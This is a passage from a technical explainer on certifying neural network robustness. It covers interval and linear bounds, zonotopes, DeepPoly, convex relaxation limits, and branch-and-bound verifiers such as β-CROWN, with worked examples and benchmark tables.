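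Rounding errors also led Reluplex to report counterexamples to property 2 for two of the 36 networks, although neither network violates the property. Wang and colleagues therefore excluded both.

ReluVal can also map the input regions where a network fails. In one test, the researchers fixed four of the inputs and varied the distance to the other aircraft from 400 to 10,000 feet. ReluVal cut this range into about 262,000 intervals and proved that the network gives the required advisory at every distance up to 6,402 feet. The intervals beyond that distance contain counterexamples. In 40 cases known to have counterexamples, ReluVal found one every time, while the Carlini and Wagner attack, started from 50 random inputs, found one in 24 cases.

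Results on images were much weaker. For an MNIST network with 1,024 hidden neurons, ReluVal proved 956 of 1,000 test images robust when each pixel could change by one step out of 255, and 721 when it could change by two. The share dropped quickly towards zero by five steps, whereas the usual MNIST budget of 0.1 is about 25 steps.

### What Neurify changed

Neurify keeps linear expressions for unstable neurons as well. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, Neurify encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

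u·z/(u − l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line is the top edge of Planet's triangle. For l = −2 and u = 2, the lines are z/2 and (z + 2)/2, and both stay within 1 of the ReLU, whereas ReluVal's constant upper bound of 2 can be too high by 2. On the two-input network, Neurify therefore gets the same bound as Planet's triangle, a margin of at least −0.5 instead of −1.5. For other budgets ε, the bound is 2.5 − 3ε, which proves robustness for ε up to about 0.83.

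On MNIST networks, using Neurify's linear bounds instead of plain intervals reduced the average width of the output range from 112 to 52 with 48 ReLUs, from 230 to 102 with 100 ReLUs, and from 1,271 to 624 with 1,024 ReLUs.

When these bounds are not enough, Neurify splits on a neuron instead of an input. It picks an unstable neuron that strongly influences the output and, like Planet, uses a linear-programming solver to check the neuron's on and off cases separately. If the solver finds a possible counterexample, Neurify runs the real network on it, because approximating the other neurons may have produced a false counterexample.

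The number of cases no longer depends on the number of pixels, but it can still grow exponentially with the number of unstable neurons. On a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, Neurify's splitting reduced the timeouts from 58 to 12 out of 100 images at a budget of five steps. At ten steps, 90 images still timed out, but at 25 steps only 45 did, probably because counterexamples had become common enough to find easily.

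Neurify could also handle a self-driving network with 30,000 inputs and 10,276 ReLUs. Wang and colleagues tested whether any allowed change to each of ten images could shift the predicted steering angle by 30 degrees or more. Neurify ruled this out for five images at a budget of one step, one image at two steps, and none at five steps.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) likewise finds input splitting intractable for images and reports that most newer verifiers split on ReLUs. Input splitting remains useful for networks with few inputs, such as controllers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes it as an option in α,β-CROWN, where the simplest rule is to split the box along its longest side.

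### What intervals can prove in principle

Interval bounds depend on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself. Take the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. Two networks that compute it are

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x between 0 and 2, interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 2 for the left-hand network. For the right-hand network, it gives the exact range, 0 to 1, because the outer ReLU removes the negative values.

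Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, use this function to introduce a general theorem. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the region are within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f. Their proof cuts f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a network for each slice whose interval bounds cannot leave that slice. At most two slices can distort each bound, so each is off by at most δ.

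Two years later, the same three researchers published a result that seems to contradict this. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) uses an example with three points on a line, where 0 should get a positive output and −2 and 2 should get negative ones. A classifier with its boundaries at −1 and 1 is robust at all three points for every budget below 1. But no ReLU network, whatever its shape, allows interval arithmetic to prove this for every such budget.

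Such a network would have to output zero at both −1 and 1, because it is continuous. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the bounds computed by interval arithmetic for some interval strictly between them include that output. For some budget below 1, the bounds around the point 0 therefore include zero, and the proof fails.

Both theorems hold because they put the budget and the network in a different order. A family of small networks illustrates this:

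g(x) = 1 − A · ReLU(x − c) − A · ReLU(−x − c), with A = 1/(1 − c) and 0 ≤ c < 1.

Every network in the family has its boundaries at −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic proves robustness at all three points for budgets below (1 + c)/2, which is 0.5 for c = 0, 0.95 for c = 0.9 and 0.995 for c = 0.99. So for each budget below 1, interval arithmetic can verify some network, but no single network works for all of those budgets. In the 2019 theorem, the error δ is fixed before the network is chosen. The 2021 theorem requires proofs arbitrarily close to the boundary, where the margin shrinks to zero, so no fixed error is small enough.

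Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit that holds well away from the boundary, but only for networks with one hidden layer. If points at 2, 4, 6 and so on alternate between two classes, intervals cannot verify such a network at a budget of 0.5 on nine or more points. A hidden neuron stays on once the input passes the value that activates it, so imprecision builds up along the line. A deeper network can remove this imprecision with further ReLUs. The 2019 theorem allows any depth, and Mirman and colleagues credit *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zi Wang and colleagues, 2020) with showing that two hidden layers are enough.

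Requiring exact bounds (δ = 0) rules out many more functions. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that interval arithmetic can give exact bounds for any piecewise-linear function of one variable that only rises or only falls. No ReLU network gives exact bounds for max(x, y), even with the tightest method that approximates each ReLU separately.

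These limits depend on networks computing with real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any rounded target function, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds exactly match the function's range on every box between −1 and 1. The 2021 argument does not apply here because floating-point numbers have gaps between them, so an output can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero.

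Mirman and colleagues use their theorem to explain why real networks have low certified accuracy, but it seems poorly suited to the usual budgets. Yang and colleagues measured CIFAR-10 classes as about 0.21 apart, so the theorem concerns proofs at budgets right up to about 0.105, more than three times the standard budget. The size of the networks needed and the difficulty of finding them are more likely obstacles. The 2019 theorem gives no training method and no useful limit on size, and Zi Wang and colleagues prove that no efficient general construction exists.

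## Proofs by abstract interpretation

Interval arithmetic encloses the neurons' possible values in a box, with a separate range for each neuron, so it loses information about how neurons that share inputs vary together. Other shapes can keep some of that information. Abstract interpretation, a theory from program analysis, gives the conditions under which a proof using any such shape is sound.

Patrick and Radhia Cousot published the theory of abstract interpretation in 1977 as a way to prove facts about a program without running it on every input. Suppose a program divides 100 by x + 1, where x is zero or greater. An analyser can ignore the exact values and track only their signs. Adding 1 to a non-negative number gives a positive number, so the program never divides by zero.

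For a neural network, the analyser starts from an abstract domain, a family of shapes such as boxes. It encloses all the allowed inputs in one shape, A, and replaces each operation f of the network with an abstract transformer F, which turns one shape into another. (These have nothing to do with the transformers used in language models.) Every abstract transformer has to meet one condition:

if a point x lies in A, then f(x) lies in F(A).

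Each step of abstract interpretation keeps every value the network can produce, so the final shape contains every possible output. If the margin is positive throughout that shape, the network is robust. The shape is usually an over-approximation, meaning it also contains points the network cannot produce, so a point with a negative margin may not be a real output. Interval arithmetic is the form of abstract interpretation that uses boxes as its shapes.

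*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) compares three domains on the points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates. The zonotope, a symmetrical shape with parallel opposite sides, contains seven, and the polyhedron, which can have flat sides at any angle, contains five. The tighter shapes also give better bounds. The minimum of 2x1 − x2 over the four points is −1, and the lower bound is −3 using the box, −2 using the zonotope and −1 using the polyhedron.

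### AI2

Gehr and colleagues built their verifier, AI2, for networks with convolutional and max-pooling layers as well as fully connected ones. AI2 handles a ReLU by cutting the shape in two where the neuron's input z is zero. It leaves the part with z ≥ 0 unchanged, sets the output to zero on the other part, and encloses both results in one new shape. With zonotopes, both steps usually add points, because part of a zonotope is rarely a zonotope. AI2 can add fewer points by keeping up to a set number of separate zonotopes instead of merging them all.

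The main tests used brightening instead of an Lp budget. Each pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ could take any value from its original up to 1, and all other pixels stayed fixed. In one image of an 8, only 84 of the 784 pixels could change at δ = 0.085. Every pixel can change under an L∞ budget of the same size, so these results give little evidence about robustness at the usual budgets.

The AI2 evaluation used 60 cases per network, combining ten images with six values of δ between 0.001 and 0.085. AI2 took at most 1.5 minutes per case on a convolutional MNIST network and at most an hour on a CIFAR-10 one. The largest network had 53,000 neurons. At δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045, AI2 proved 80% of the MNIST cases with zonotopes and none with boxes. Polyhedra were impractical because they took several days even on the smallest networks.

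Gehr and colleagues also compared AI2 with Reluplex on fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per case. On a network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 with up to 64 zonotopes proved 57 of the 60 cases and Reluplex proved three. With nine such layers, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex none, although Reluplex found counterexamples for some of the unproved cases, which AI2 cannot do.

In another test, AI2 measured how far 20 MNIST images could move in the direction of the fast gradient sign attack before the proof failed. The distance averaged 0.026 for an undefended network and 0.209 for one trained on PGD examples. Two defences that trained against single-step attacks reached only 0.031 and 0.042. These proofs cover a single line through each image, so they rule out the single-step attack but not PGD, which can leave the line.

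### Zonotopes and DeepZ

A zonotope describes each value by an affine form, which is a centre plus multiples of noise symbols e1, e2 and so on, each between −1 and 1:

x = a0 + a1e1 + a2e2 + … + apep.

Several values can share a noise symbol, which records how they vary together. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives an example in which two such values cancel to exactly zero. If x lies between 0 and 1, its affine form is 0.5 + 0.5e1, so x − x is 0. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 for the same expression.

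On the two-input network at ε = 1, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. Affine forms pass through such linear layers exactly, so only the unstable ReLUs need approximation.

AI2's cutting and merging is slow and imprecise, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, replaced it with a formula. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, their verifier, DeepZ, sets

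h = λz + μ + μe_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

This fills the band between the two parallel lines that Neurify uses, and the new noise symbol, e_new, gives the position within the band. A band with a different slope would also be sound, but Singh and colleagues prove that this slope minimises the band's area.

For both neurons in the two-input network, l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5:

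h1 = 0.5(e1 + e2) + 0.5 + 0.5e3

h2 = 0.5(e1 − e2) + 0.5 + 0.5e4

h1 + h2 = 1 + e1 + 0.5e3 + 0.5e4

The e2 terms cancel because both neurons share that symbol. The sum lies between −1 and 3, so the margin is at least −0.5, the same bound as Neurify's.

DeepZ also stores each coefficient as a narrow interval and rounds its ends outwards, so rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof. On an MNIST network with 88,500 neurons, it proved robustness for 97% of the test cases at an L∞ budget of 0.1, in an average of 133 seconds. Certified training had made that network easier to verify.

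Researchers have since extended zonotopes to other questions. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) applies them to robustness over a whole input space instead of around one image. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) uses them to bound the error from storing a network's numbers at lower precision.

### DeepPoly and back-substitution

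DeepZ's affine forms allow h1 + h2 to be as low as −1, although ReLU outputs are never negative. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepPoly, which avoids this. For each neuron, DeepPoly stores a numeric range, along with one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound written in terms of earlier neurons.

For an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly uses the top edge of Planet's triangle as the upper bound. To minimise the enclosed area, it uses h ≥ 0 as the lower bound when u ≤ −l and h ≥ z otherwise. The triangle uses both lower bounds, but a sum of p such neurons could then have 2ᵖ different lower bounds, which is too many to track.

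To bound a neuron or the margin, DeepPoly replaces each neuron in its formula with a bound in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. For a lower bound, it uses the lower bound of every neuron with a positive coefficient and the upper bound of every neuron with a negative one. On the two-input network at ε = 1, each ReLU is at most 0.5z + 1, so

m = 2.5 − h1 − h2

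m ≥ 2.5 − (0.5z1 + 1) − (0.5z2 + 1) = 0.5 − 0.5(z1 + z2)

m ≥ 0.5 − x1 ≥ −0.5.

The x2 terms cancel in the last step because z1 + z2 = 2x1, so h1 + h2 is at most x1 + 2, as with Planet's triangle. If DeepPoly had used the numeric upper bound of 2 for each ReLU at the start, it would have got −1.5, the same as the interval result. DeepPoly's bound, like Neurify's, certifies the network only for ε below about 0.833.

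DeepZ gives the same lower bound on this margin, but DeepPoly would do better if the network had another layer. If a further ReLU took h1 + h2 as its input, DeepPoly's range for that input would be 0 to 3, so the ReLU would always be on and need no approximation. DeepZ's range would be −1 to 3, so it would treat the ReLU as unstable and lose more precision. Singh and colleagues use a network with the same first layer as their worked example.

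They compared the two verifiers on the first 100 test images of each data set, leaving out those that the network misclassified:

| Network | L∞ budget | Proved by DeepZ | Proved by DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,810 ReLUs, ordinary training | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, 3,010 tanh neurons, adversarial training | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| MNIST, 34,688 ReLUs, certified training | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
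| MNIST, 34,688 ReLUs, certified training | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, 7,178 ReLUs, fully connected | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, 62,464 ReLUs, certified training | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

DeepPoly usually proved more than DeepZ, but not always, because choosing the smallest area for each neuron does not guarantee the best bound at the output. It was faster than DeepZ on fully connected networks and slower on convolutional ones. In the last row, DeepPoly averaged 331 seconds per image and DeepZ averaged 46.

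The budget of 0.001 for the fully connected CIFAR-10 network is about a quarter of the gap between adjacent pixel values in an 8-bit image. A box of that size around a stored photograph contains no other 8-bit image, so the 84% has little practical meaning. The budget of 0.008 in the last row is close to the standard 2/255.

DeepPoly can also verify robustness to some changes, such as rotations, that Lp budgets don't describe. It proved that one MNIST network correctly classifies a particular image of a 3 after each pixel changes by up to 0.001 and the image is then rotated by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. The proof took eight minutes and required splitting the range of angles into many smaller ones.

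### The same bounds from optimisation

Other researchers reached nearly the same formulas by treating verification as an optimisation problem. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows how the methods are related. Fast-Lin (Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues, 2018) encloses an unstable ReLU between the same parallel lines as DeepZ and Neurify. CROWN (Huan Zhang and colleagues, later in 2018) chooses the slope of the lower line separately for each neuron, as DeepPoly does. The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on CROWN, and Ladner and colleagues report that it improves the bounds further by gradient ascent.

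Also in 2018, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter approached the problem using linear-programming duality. Once every ReLU has linear bounds, finding the smallest margin those bounds allow is a linear program. Solving it exactly is slow for a large network, but duality gives valid lower bounds on that margin without an exact solution.

The two-input network shows how. At ε = 1, h ≤ 0.5z + 1 for each neuron, so h − 0.5z − 1 is never positive. Adding a multiple w ≥ 0 of this expression for each neuron to the margin can therefore only lower it:

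m ≥ 2.5 − h1 − h2 + w(h1 − 0.5z1 − 1) + w(h2 − 0.5z2 − 1)

= 2.5 − 2w − (1 − w)(h1 + h2) − w·x1.

Both ReLUs output at most 2, and x1 is at most 1. Setting w = 0 gives the interval bound of −1.5, w = 0.5 gives −1, and w = 1 gives −0.5, which is the tightest. Every choice of w gives a sound bound, so a verifier can guess w quickly, and a poor guess only loosens the bound. Wong and Kolter's method computes suitable weights for the whole network in one backward pass. Salman and colleagues show that this pass reproduces Fast-Lin or CROWN exactly, depending on the slope of the lower lines.

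### The single-neuron barrier

All these methods enclose the graph of each ReLU's output h against its input z separately from the others. The tightest convex shape around that graph is Planet's triangle. A linear program that uses the triangle for every unstable neuron, with the tightest ranges such programs can compute, therefore gives the best bound any of these methods can reach. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. They also prove that the dual of the original problem, with the exact ReLUs, gives the same bound, so duality cannot improve on it.

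On the two-input network, DeepZ and DeepPoly already reach the barrier. At the input (1, 0), both ReLUs output 1, but each triangle allows 1.5, so their sum can be 3, while the true sum never exceeds 2 in the square. No method of this kind can certify the network for budgets from 0.833 up to the true limit of 1.25.

Salman and colleagues measured the barrier on trained networks by solving the linear programs for every neuron, which took 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. The results below are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The fast method is Wong and Kolter's, and the mixed-integer solver had a limit of one hour per image.

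| Training and L∞ budget | Accuracy under PGD | Certified, mixed-integer solver | Certified, best single-neuron bound | Certified, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 79.63% | 51.33% | 34.30% | 24.15% |
| Adversarial, 0.03 | 95.83% | 94.22% | 89.96% | 86.60% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |
| Certified, 0.3 | 42.71% | 40.15% | 39.83% | 33.15% |

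For the adversarially trained network at a perturbation limit of 0.1, the extra computation raised certified accuracy by about 10 points over the fast method. The mixed-integer solver proved at least another 27% of the images robust, and no single-neuron method can prove those. The barrier may prevent proofs for an even larger share, because the solver ran out of time on many images. For networks with certified training, the barrier lowered certified accuracy by less than three points.

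They also compared the largest budget that each method could certify with the smallest adversarial change that PGD found. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the PGD change was 1.5 to 5 times the certified budget, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 to 2 times. These ratios come from only ten images per data set. PGD does not always find the smallest change, so part of the gap may be due to the attack.

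### Ways past the barrier

The barrier applies only when a verifier treats a ReLU as a function of the single number z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) instead encloses the weighted sum and the ReLU together, as a function of all the neuron's inputs. On the two-input network at ε = 1, this gives

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2.

Adding these gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so the margin is at least 0.5, which is the exact minimum. The number of possible inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a neuron, so the algorithms add them only as needed. Even the faster of the two algorithms in that paper outperformed the best possible single-neuron bound on its test networks.

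Two other verifiers, kPoly (2019) and PRIMA (2022), bound several ReLUs in a layer together. For the two ReLUs here, h1 + h2 is a convex function of the inputs, so a linear upper bound that holds at the four corners of the square holds everywhere in it. The bound h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 holds at all four corners, and it again gives a margin of at least 0.5.

Enclosing the ReLUs jointly helps only if the verifier also tracks the relation between z1 and z2, which here is z1 + z2 = 2x1. If it used only their separate ranges, it would have to allow a sum of 4, as interval arithmetic does.

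The amount of computation rises quickly with group size. A group of k ReLUs can have up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns, and 100 unstable neurons form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Verifiers therefore use small groups and only some of the combinations. PRIMA also saves time by approximating the joint enclosures instead of computing them exactly.

Semidefinite relaxations, which Aditi Raghunathan and colleagues applied to ReLU networks in 2018, use products of neuron values. A ReLU's output is either 0 or z, so h² = hz in both cases. Writing s for h1 + h2 and d for h1 − h2, the two equations for this network add up to

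s² + d² = 2(x1s + x2d).

Since x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, this gives (s − 1)² + (|d| − 1)² ≤ 2. The sum s is therefore at most 1 + √2, or about 2.414, and the margin is at least 0.086, which proves the network robust at ε = 1. A semidefinite relaxation gives a bound at least this good.

To do this automatically, the relaxation replaces each product of two values with an entry in a matrix and optimises the whole matrix. An MNIST network with 784 inputs and 500 neurons needs about 826,000 distinct entries, which makes the method far slower than back-substitution. Salman and colleagues also saw no clear way to extend it to other nonlinear functions, such as max-pooling.

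| Method | Smallest margin it allows at ε = 1 | Certifies budgets below |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | 0.625 |
| DeepZ, DeepPoly or Planet's triangle | −0.5 | 0.833 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | at least 0.086 | at least 1.035 |
| Weighted sum and ReLU together | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Both ReLUs jointly | 0.5 | 1.25 |

The last two methods are exact here because the network is so small. On deeper networks they usually leave a gap, which verifiers close by splitting the problem into cases.

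### Transformers

Attention layers in transformer language models multiply values that both depend on the input. Suppose one multiplies 1 + 0.5e1 by 1 − 0.5e1. The product is 1 − 0.25e1², which lies between 0.75 and 1. Intervals give a range of 0.25 to 2.25. An affine form cannot contain e1², and a simple rule that replaces the square with a new noise symbol gives 0.75 to 1.25. A polynomial zonotope can contain powers and products of noise symbols, so it represents the result exactly.

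*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses polynomial zonotopes with added constraints to analyse transformers. Some of the constraints come from the architecture. For example, the attention weights over the words of a text always add up to 1, which rules out many combinations that a separate range for each weight would allow. The pretrained models are BERT-tiny, tested on a sentence sentiment data set, and GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. The aim is to extend findings about a model's internal workings from a single input to all inputs near it, rather than to certify accuracy on a test set.

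CROWN-style bounds also work on transformers. Ladner and colleagues report that the software library behind α,β-CROWN supports transformers, and its developers entered every benchmark in the 2026 competition, including one with a vision transformer.

For text, the perturbation is usually a change to the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each word or part of a word inside the model, limited by an L∞ budget. Replacing a word swaps its embedding for another fixed list, so a proof covers the replacement only if the new word's embedding lies within the budget.

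## Combining bounds with case splitting

Interval and linear bounds are fast but often too loose to prove anything. A solver that works through on-off patterns is exact but may not finish, so most current verifiers combine the two approaches. They bound the margin over all the allowed inputs and, if the bound is too loose, split the problem into cases and bound each one separately.

Optimisation researchers call this branch and bound. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* showed that Reluplex, Planet and mixed-integer solvers were already forms of it. For a robustness question, the loop is:

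1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the current set of inputs.
2. If the bound is positive, the set is proved and needs no more work.
3. If not, test some inputs from the set, and stop if one of them is an adversarial example.
4. If none is, choose a ReLU or an input and split the set in two.
5. Repeat with another unproved set. When none remain, the network is robust.

The verifiers described so far differ mainly in how they carry out these steps:

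| Verifier | Lower bound from | Splits on | Looks for counterexamples by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u | ReLUs it has repaired too often | repairing ReLU pairs |
| Planet | the triangle | ReLUs, in no set order | fixing every ReLU |
| Mixed-integer solver | the triangle | one binary variable per unstable ReLU | the solver's own search |
| ReluVal | symbolic intervals | inputs | testing the midpoint |

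Seeing the verifiers this way made it easy to recombine their parts. *A Unified View* introduced BaBSB, a verifier that splits on inputs and uses Planet's triangle, but recomputes every neuron's range after each split. BaBSB settled 98.4% of 188 ACAS Xu queries within an hour each, while Reluplex settled 79.3% within two hours each. BaBSB took 1.81 seconds per case, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but needed far fewer cases because its bounds were tighter. A variant that split on ReLUs, as Planet does, also clearly outperformed Planet, so the gain came largely from recomputing the ranges.

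### Three cases for the two-input network

On the two-input network at ε = 1, the linear bound over the whole square is −0.5. The bound is lowest along the right-hand edge, so a verifier might test (1, 0), where the true margin is 0.5. This point is not a counterexample, so the verifier splits on z1.

As in the earlier exact proofs, the case z1 ≤ 0 gives a margin of at least 0.5. If z1 ≥ 0, then h1 equals z1 exactly, but h2 still needs its linear upper bound:

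m ≥ 2.5 − z1 − (0.5z2 + 1) = 1.5 − 1.5x1 − 0.5x2.

The minimum is −0.5, at (1, 1), which is no better than before the split. The verifier therefore splits this case again, on z2, which makes both ReLUs linear.

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −0.5 | split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | proved |
| z1 ≥ 0 | −0.5 | split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | proved |
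| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | 0.5 | proved |

The three proved cases cover the square, so the network is robust at (0, 0). Neither intervals nor linear bounds could prove this without splitting. The mixed-integer solver went through the same five cases but solved a linear program for each, while each bound here takes only a few substitutions.

### Choosing what to split

For images, verifiers usually split on ReLUs instead of inputs. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) introduced BaBSR, a rule for choosing ReLUs that works on convolutional networks with many inputs. BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would improve the bound, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate.

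BaBSR ranks candidate splits by a quick estimate, which can be wrong. Filtered smart branching (FSB), which De Palma and co-authors published in 2021, computes actual bounds for both halves of BaBSR's best few candidates and keeps the split that helps most. Other researchers trained a graph neural network to choose the split.

On one CIFAR-10 network, the same verifier needed an average of 205 cases per query with the BaBSR splitting rule and 41 with FSB. Neither rule helps on the two-input network, because its symmetry makes z1 and z2 equally good choices, and splitting on either leaves one half with a bound of −0.5.

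### How α,β-CROWN computes a bound

The verifier α,β-CROWN follows the loop above. The α and β in its name refer to two sets of adjustable numbers in its bounds, both of which appear in *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Shiqi Wang, the paper's lead author, also led the earlier work on ReluVal and Neurify.

α is the slope of the line below each unstable ReLU. DeepPoly sets this slope to 0 or 1, but h ≥ αz holds for any α from 0 to 1. Suppose a network has a connection that bypasses the ReLU, so that a later layer computes h − 0.5z, with z between −2 and 2. The true minimum is zero. Replacing h with αz gives (α − 0.5)z, which can be as low as −1 when α is 0 or 1. When α is 0.5, the bound is exactly zero. The best slope for one neuron depends on the slopes of others, so the verifier adjusts them all together by gradient ascent on the final bound.

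β brings a split into the bound. Back-substitution ends with a linear formula in the inputs, which the verifier minimises over the whole box, including points outside the current case. On the two-input network this did no harm, because the worst corner always satisfied the split. But suppose another network has the same first neuron, and its bound in the case z1 ≤ 0 is

m ≥ 1 − x1 − 0.5x2.

Over the square, the minimum is −0.5, at (1, 1). But z1 is 2 at that point, so it does not belong to this case. Because z1 is never positive here, adding βz1 for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the right-hand side, and the result is still a valid bound:

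m ≥ 1 − (1 − β)x1 − (0.5 − β)x2.

With β = 0.5, the x2 term disappears and the minimum rises to 0.5, which proves the case. β is a Lagrange multiplier that penalises violations of the constraint z1 ≤ 0. For a split with z ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βz instead of adding it.

Any α between 0 and 1 and any β ≥ 0 give a sound bound, so the verifier can stop adjusting them at any time. Wang and colleagues adjusted them for 20 steps. They also proved that the best α and β give the same bound as a linear program with the triangle relaxation for each unsplit ReLU and a constraint for each split, if both methods start from the same neuron ranges.

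Some combinations of splits are impossible because no input satisfies every split in them. An earlier verifier that used CROWN without β could not detect these cases, so it needed a linear-programming solver to be complete. With β, the bound for an impossible case can rise without limit, and the verifier discards the case once the bound is positive. When every unstable ReLU is split, the network is linear and the best β gives the exact minimum, so the method is complete.

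Back-substitution consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many cases at once. Wang and colleagues split between 8 and 4,096 cases at a time, depending on the network. *A Unified View* had recomputed every neuron's range after each split. This took too much computation, so Wang and colleagues computed the ranges once at the start and afterwards updated only those of the split neurons. Each bound was looser, but on most networks the verifier finished sooner because it could process many more cases.

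### What the speed achieved

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three small CIFAR-10 networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, with 100 queries per network and a one-hour limit per query. The table gives the average time in seconds, with the share of queries that timed out in brackets.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR rule | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
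| Mixed-integer solver | 2,850 (68%) | 2,418 (46%) | 2,302 (40%) |
| CROWN bounds without β, on a GPU | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| BaDNB, on a GPU, FSB rule | 309 (7%) | 166 (4%) | 10.5 (0%) |
| β-CROWN, on a GPU, BaBSR rule | 226 (6%) | 118 (3%) | 6.1 (0%) |
| β-CROWN, on a GPU, FSB rule | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

The paper claims a speed-up of up to three orders of magnitude over verifiers based on linear programs. Measured by average time, β-CROWN with FSB was 20 times as fast on Base, 37 times on Wide and 483 times on Deep. Timeouts lower these ratios. If each timeout counts as a full hour, three unfinished queries account for about 108 seconds of the 118-second average on Base. β-CROWN with FSB was only 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as BaDNB, a verifier from the same year with the same branching rule.

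The comparison isn't fully controlled, because Wang and colleagues took the other verifiers' times from earlier reports. But hardware explains only part of the gain, since β-CROWN was still more than nine times as fast as the linear-programming verifier when run on a single processor core, averaging 249 seconds on Base.

With the BaBSR rule on Base, the linear-programming verifier examined about 1,000 cases per query, or roughly one every two seconds, while β-CROWN examined about 510,000, or more than 2,000 a second.

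A verifier that can examine so many cases can also do better than one that computes a single, tighter bound. Wang and colleagues compared certified accuracy on 200 images for each of several adversarially trained networks, including these three:

| Network and L∞ budget | CROWN or DeepPoly | Semidefinite relaxation | PRIMA | β-CROWN with splitting | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.0% | 43.4% | 44.5% | 70.5% | 76.5% |
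| CIFAR-10, smaller network, 2/255 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, larger network, 2/255 | 21.5% | 32.8% | 38.0% | 46.5% | 65.0% |

The semidefinite relaxation took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN averaged between 6 and 32 seconds. Each β-CROWN bound is still limited by the single-neuron barrier, but the bounds tighten with further splitting because each split replaces one neuron's triangle relaxation with an exact linear function. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, 18.5% of the images remained undecided.

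### Why unstable neurons set the cost

With N unstable neurons, the search can reach 2ᴺ cases. At 2,250 cases a second, 20 unstable neurons would take at most eight minutes, but 40 could take more than 15 years.

In practice, a verifier with good bounds proves most cases long before it has split every neuron. But unstable neurons also loosen the bounds, because the verifier replaces the exact ReLU at each one with a triangle. A network with more unstable neurons therefore has more possible splits, and the verifier has to make more of those splits before a bound becomes positive.

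*A Unified View* varied one property of a small network at a time and found that queries took longer with more inputs, with wider layers, and when the smallest true margin was close to zero. A bound that is 0.02 too low is enough to prove robustness when the smallest margin is 0.5, but not when it is 0.01. All the solvers showed similar trends, so some queries seem to be hard for any method of this kind.

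Wang and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that all branch-and-bound verifiers were limited to networks far below ImageNet scale. Their proof of completeness applies only to ReLUs, which become linear after one split. An S-shaped function such as tanh remains curved no matter how many times the verifier splits its range. GenBaB, a later addition to α,β-CROWN, extends splitting to such functions.

### Cutting planes and learned clauses

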